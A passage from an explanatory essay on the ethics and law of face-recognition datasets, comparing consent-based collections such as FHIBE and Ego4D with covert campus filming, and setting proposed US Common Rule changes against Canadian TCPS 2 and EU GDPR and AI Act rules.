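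The pictures also don't show people walking with friends, disappearing behind a bus or coming back in January in a different coat, all of which the Colorado Springs and Duke cameras could capture. Each scene contains one person, and the staff put boxes over anyone else who strayed into view. More elaborate staging can fix some of this. Cornett and colleagues list two earlier IARPA datasets that staged groups of people in places such as a mock market, a bus stop and a station, though with only 100 and 202 subjects. But volunteers can't easily supply the face of someone who doesn't know about the camera. Boult's main argument for secrecy fails if this has little effect on recognition, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect.

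IARPA also controls who gets the data. Government researchers and their contractors can apply, but they need the agency's approval and an ethics board's review. These controls would have prevented the free downloads that spread the Duke footage, but they also shut out critics who might want to test the software independently. Cornett and colleagues describe recruiting participants and protecting their privacy, but not what the consent form covered. That would matter to someone who volunteered for "research" and whose gait now helps a military drone recognise people.

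Sony's AI research division tried to meet a stricter standard with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it released in November 2025. The dataset has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the people in the pictures, and they can withdraw their consent. Where a stranger appeared in the background, researchers replaced that person with computer-generated scenery. The dataset is meant for testing whether software works equally well for different people, and its terms restrict other uses.

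FHIBE shows that informed consent can work across dozens of countries, but not that it can supply as many pictures as developers want. One team in the 2017 contest on the Colorado Springs data had trained on about nine million face images, almost 900 times as many as FHIBE contains. So consent looks practical for testing software, but much harder for training it. FHIBE's photographs are also ones that people chose to submit, so testing on them gives little evidence of how software performs on a blurred figure seen from a roof.

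Few research groups have as much money as Sony. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, a study funded by Sony. Several described costs they could not cover, and one had spent two years downloading files by hand to stay within the law. Others complained that the field gives more credit for new models than for careful data work. One said that scraping the web was probably the most efficient way to build even a fair dataset, and that collecting diverse data ethically was "really hard and really expensive". Interviewees also could not find out who was using their data after release. Most of them worked in North America or Europe. The sample excluded people who took no interest in fairness, so the interviewees may view the incentives more favorably than the field as a whole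 does.

Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,600 hours of video from cameras that over 900 volunteers wore in daily life, offers a compromise for places where not everyone can sign a consent form. Facebook, now Meta, and a group of universities built it in nine countries, and each university put its part of the filming through its own ethics review. The wearers consented, and the teams blurred the faces and other identifying details of bystanders who had not. They left faces visible in some recordings made in closed settings where everyone present had consented.

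A campus study could ask a few dozen people for consent to track them and blur the rest. Blurring leaves clothing and build visible, so bystanders would get less protection than volunteers. But a professor who labelled only the volunteers would not create a numbered record of everyone else.

### Changing the Common Rule

All of these measures would be voluntary for universities, but a change to the Common Rule would be binding, at least for federally funded work.

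The most important passage is the definition of private information, which covers behaviour where people can expect that "no observation or recording" is happening. If the agencies replaced this with an expectation of not being recorded *in identifiable form*, a student on a campus path could be a human subject whenever a researcher kept a recognisable picture of her. On its own, that change would be far too broad, because it would also cover historians using old news footage of living people and planners using traffic cameras.

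The agencies would therefore have to pair it with an easy exemption. They could exempt recordings in public places if researchers deleted identifiable images soon after extracting what they needed, and require limited review for anyone who wanted to keep or publish them. Changing only the exemption for public behaviour would achieve little, because an office that decides a study has no human subjects never considers that exemption.

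A different kind of proposal would remove the clause under which boards are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of knowledge. Boards could then discuss how better face recognition affects society, but only in the minority of image projects where they weigh risks at all. They would also gain the power over research topics that defenders of academic freedom fear most. Stanford's panel considers the same questions without a change in the law, and it cannot forbid anything by itself.

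Rule-making is slow, and the last revision of the Common Rule took about eight years from the first request for comments. The current mood also favours less regulation. In September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies*, which offers 53 options for reducing the administrative load on researchers, including in human subjects research. HHS, which plans to rewrite the Common Rule, reportedly disbanded its advisory committee SACHRP in spring 2025. A rewrite could in principle deal with images, but nothing in the public account of HHS's plans suggests that it will.

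A federal department can act sooner by attaching conditions to the projects it funds. IARPA, for example, requires users of the BRIAR data to go through an ethics board. The Navy could have set a similar condition for the Colorado Springs project.

### The same camera in Canada and the European Union

Canadian and European rules lead to different answers about the professor with a camera in her window. The comparison follows the example's five steps.

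| Step | United States, usual reading | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Count and delete | No human subjects | No review | Data protection law applies briefly if people are recognisable |
| (b) Keep faces | No human subjects, or exempt | No review if nothing she publishes identifies anyone | Notice, a legal basis and safeguards |
| (c) Track by number | Same as (b), or limited review | Doubtful; she should ask the board | As (b), and probably a formal risk assessment |
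| (d) Match to ID photographs | Expedited or full review | Review | Strict rules for biometric data |
| (e) Publish the set | No change from the earlier step | Review | Hard to justify for open release |

Canada's three federal research funders require the institutions they fund to follow the Tri-Council Policy Statement (TCPS 2). Article 2.3 exempts observation of people in public places from review if the researcher stages nothing and does not interact with people directly, the people have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and the published results do not allow anyone to identify specific individuals.

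The publication condition makes the Canadian rule better suited to datasets than the American one. A professor in Toronto could film the path and publish a paper about her counting method without asking anyone, but she would need to go to her research ethics board before posting recognisable faces. Boult's study would probably have needed review in Canada just because it released the pictures. The condition has little effect on other research, because a sociologist who describes how crowds move would not need to change anything.

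For material that someone else has already posted, Article 2.2 exempts research on information in the public domain only if the people concerned also have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Under this rule, Karl Ricanek's university could not have relied only on the fact that YouTube is public. It would have had to ask whether people who recorded their gender transitions for viewers expected privacy from a face recognition laboratory. A board might still have decided that they did not.

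The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not the project counts as research or the person is in public. Whether someone is identifiable depends on the means that the researcher or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. A clear photograph of a face will normally be covered. The law also applies to companies, which partly answers the objection that stricter rules for professors would leave firms free to carry on.

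The professor therefore needs a legal basis, which need not be consent. For a public university, it is often the university's task in the public interest. She also has to notify the people she films. The GDPR excuses researchers from giving notice when it would take disproportionate effort, but only for data they got from another source. European regulators treat footage from a researcher's own camera as data collected from the people filmed, so she would normally need at least a sign by the path. A hidden telephoto lens would be very hard to defend unless national law exempted academic work, as the GDPR allows.

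Under EU law, photographs become especially sensitive data only when someone processes them with technical means that can uniquely identify a person. The researcher then needs explicit consent or a specific research provision in EU or national law. American agencies drew a similar line in 2017, but European law protects photographs even without such processing.

Research does get concessions. Researchers may reuse data collected for another purpose and keep it for longer, provided they protect it, for instance by storing only what they need and replacing names with codes. They may also refuse a request to delete someone's data if deletion would seriously impair the research. Posting the data openly on a website makes these conditions hard to meet, because researchers can't show that the files are protected if they don't know who has them.

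The GDPR's weakness is that the researcher's own institution makes most of these decisions. Researchers can usually consult a data protection officer, but no EU-wide law requires an ethics committee for a study like this one. Regulators mostly act after a complaint, and people who don't know they are in a dataset seldom complain. Guidance is still developing. TechInHSR's *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports new EU documents from April and May 2026 that bear on AI research. The May document, on researchers' use of generative AI, is not binding.

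Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the act doesn't cover AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The European Commission's guidelines also exclude from the ban face collections used only to train or test a model, without identifying the people in them. A university could therefore probably build a dataset like MegaFace, with faces taken in bulk from Flickr, without breaking the AI Act. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, and the ban would apply to a company that turned the pictures into a searchable database of people.
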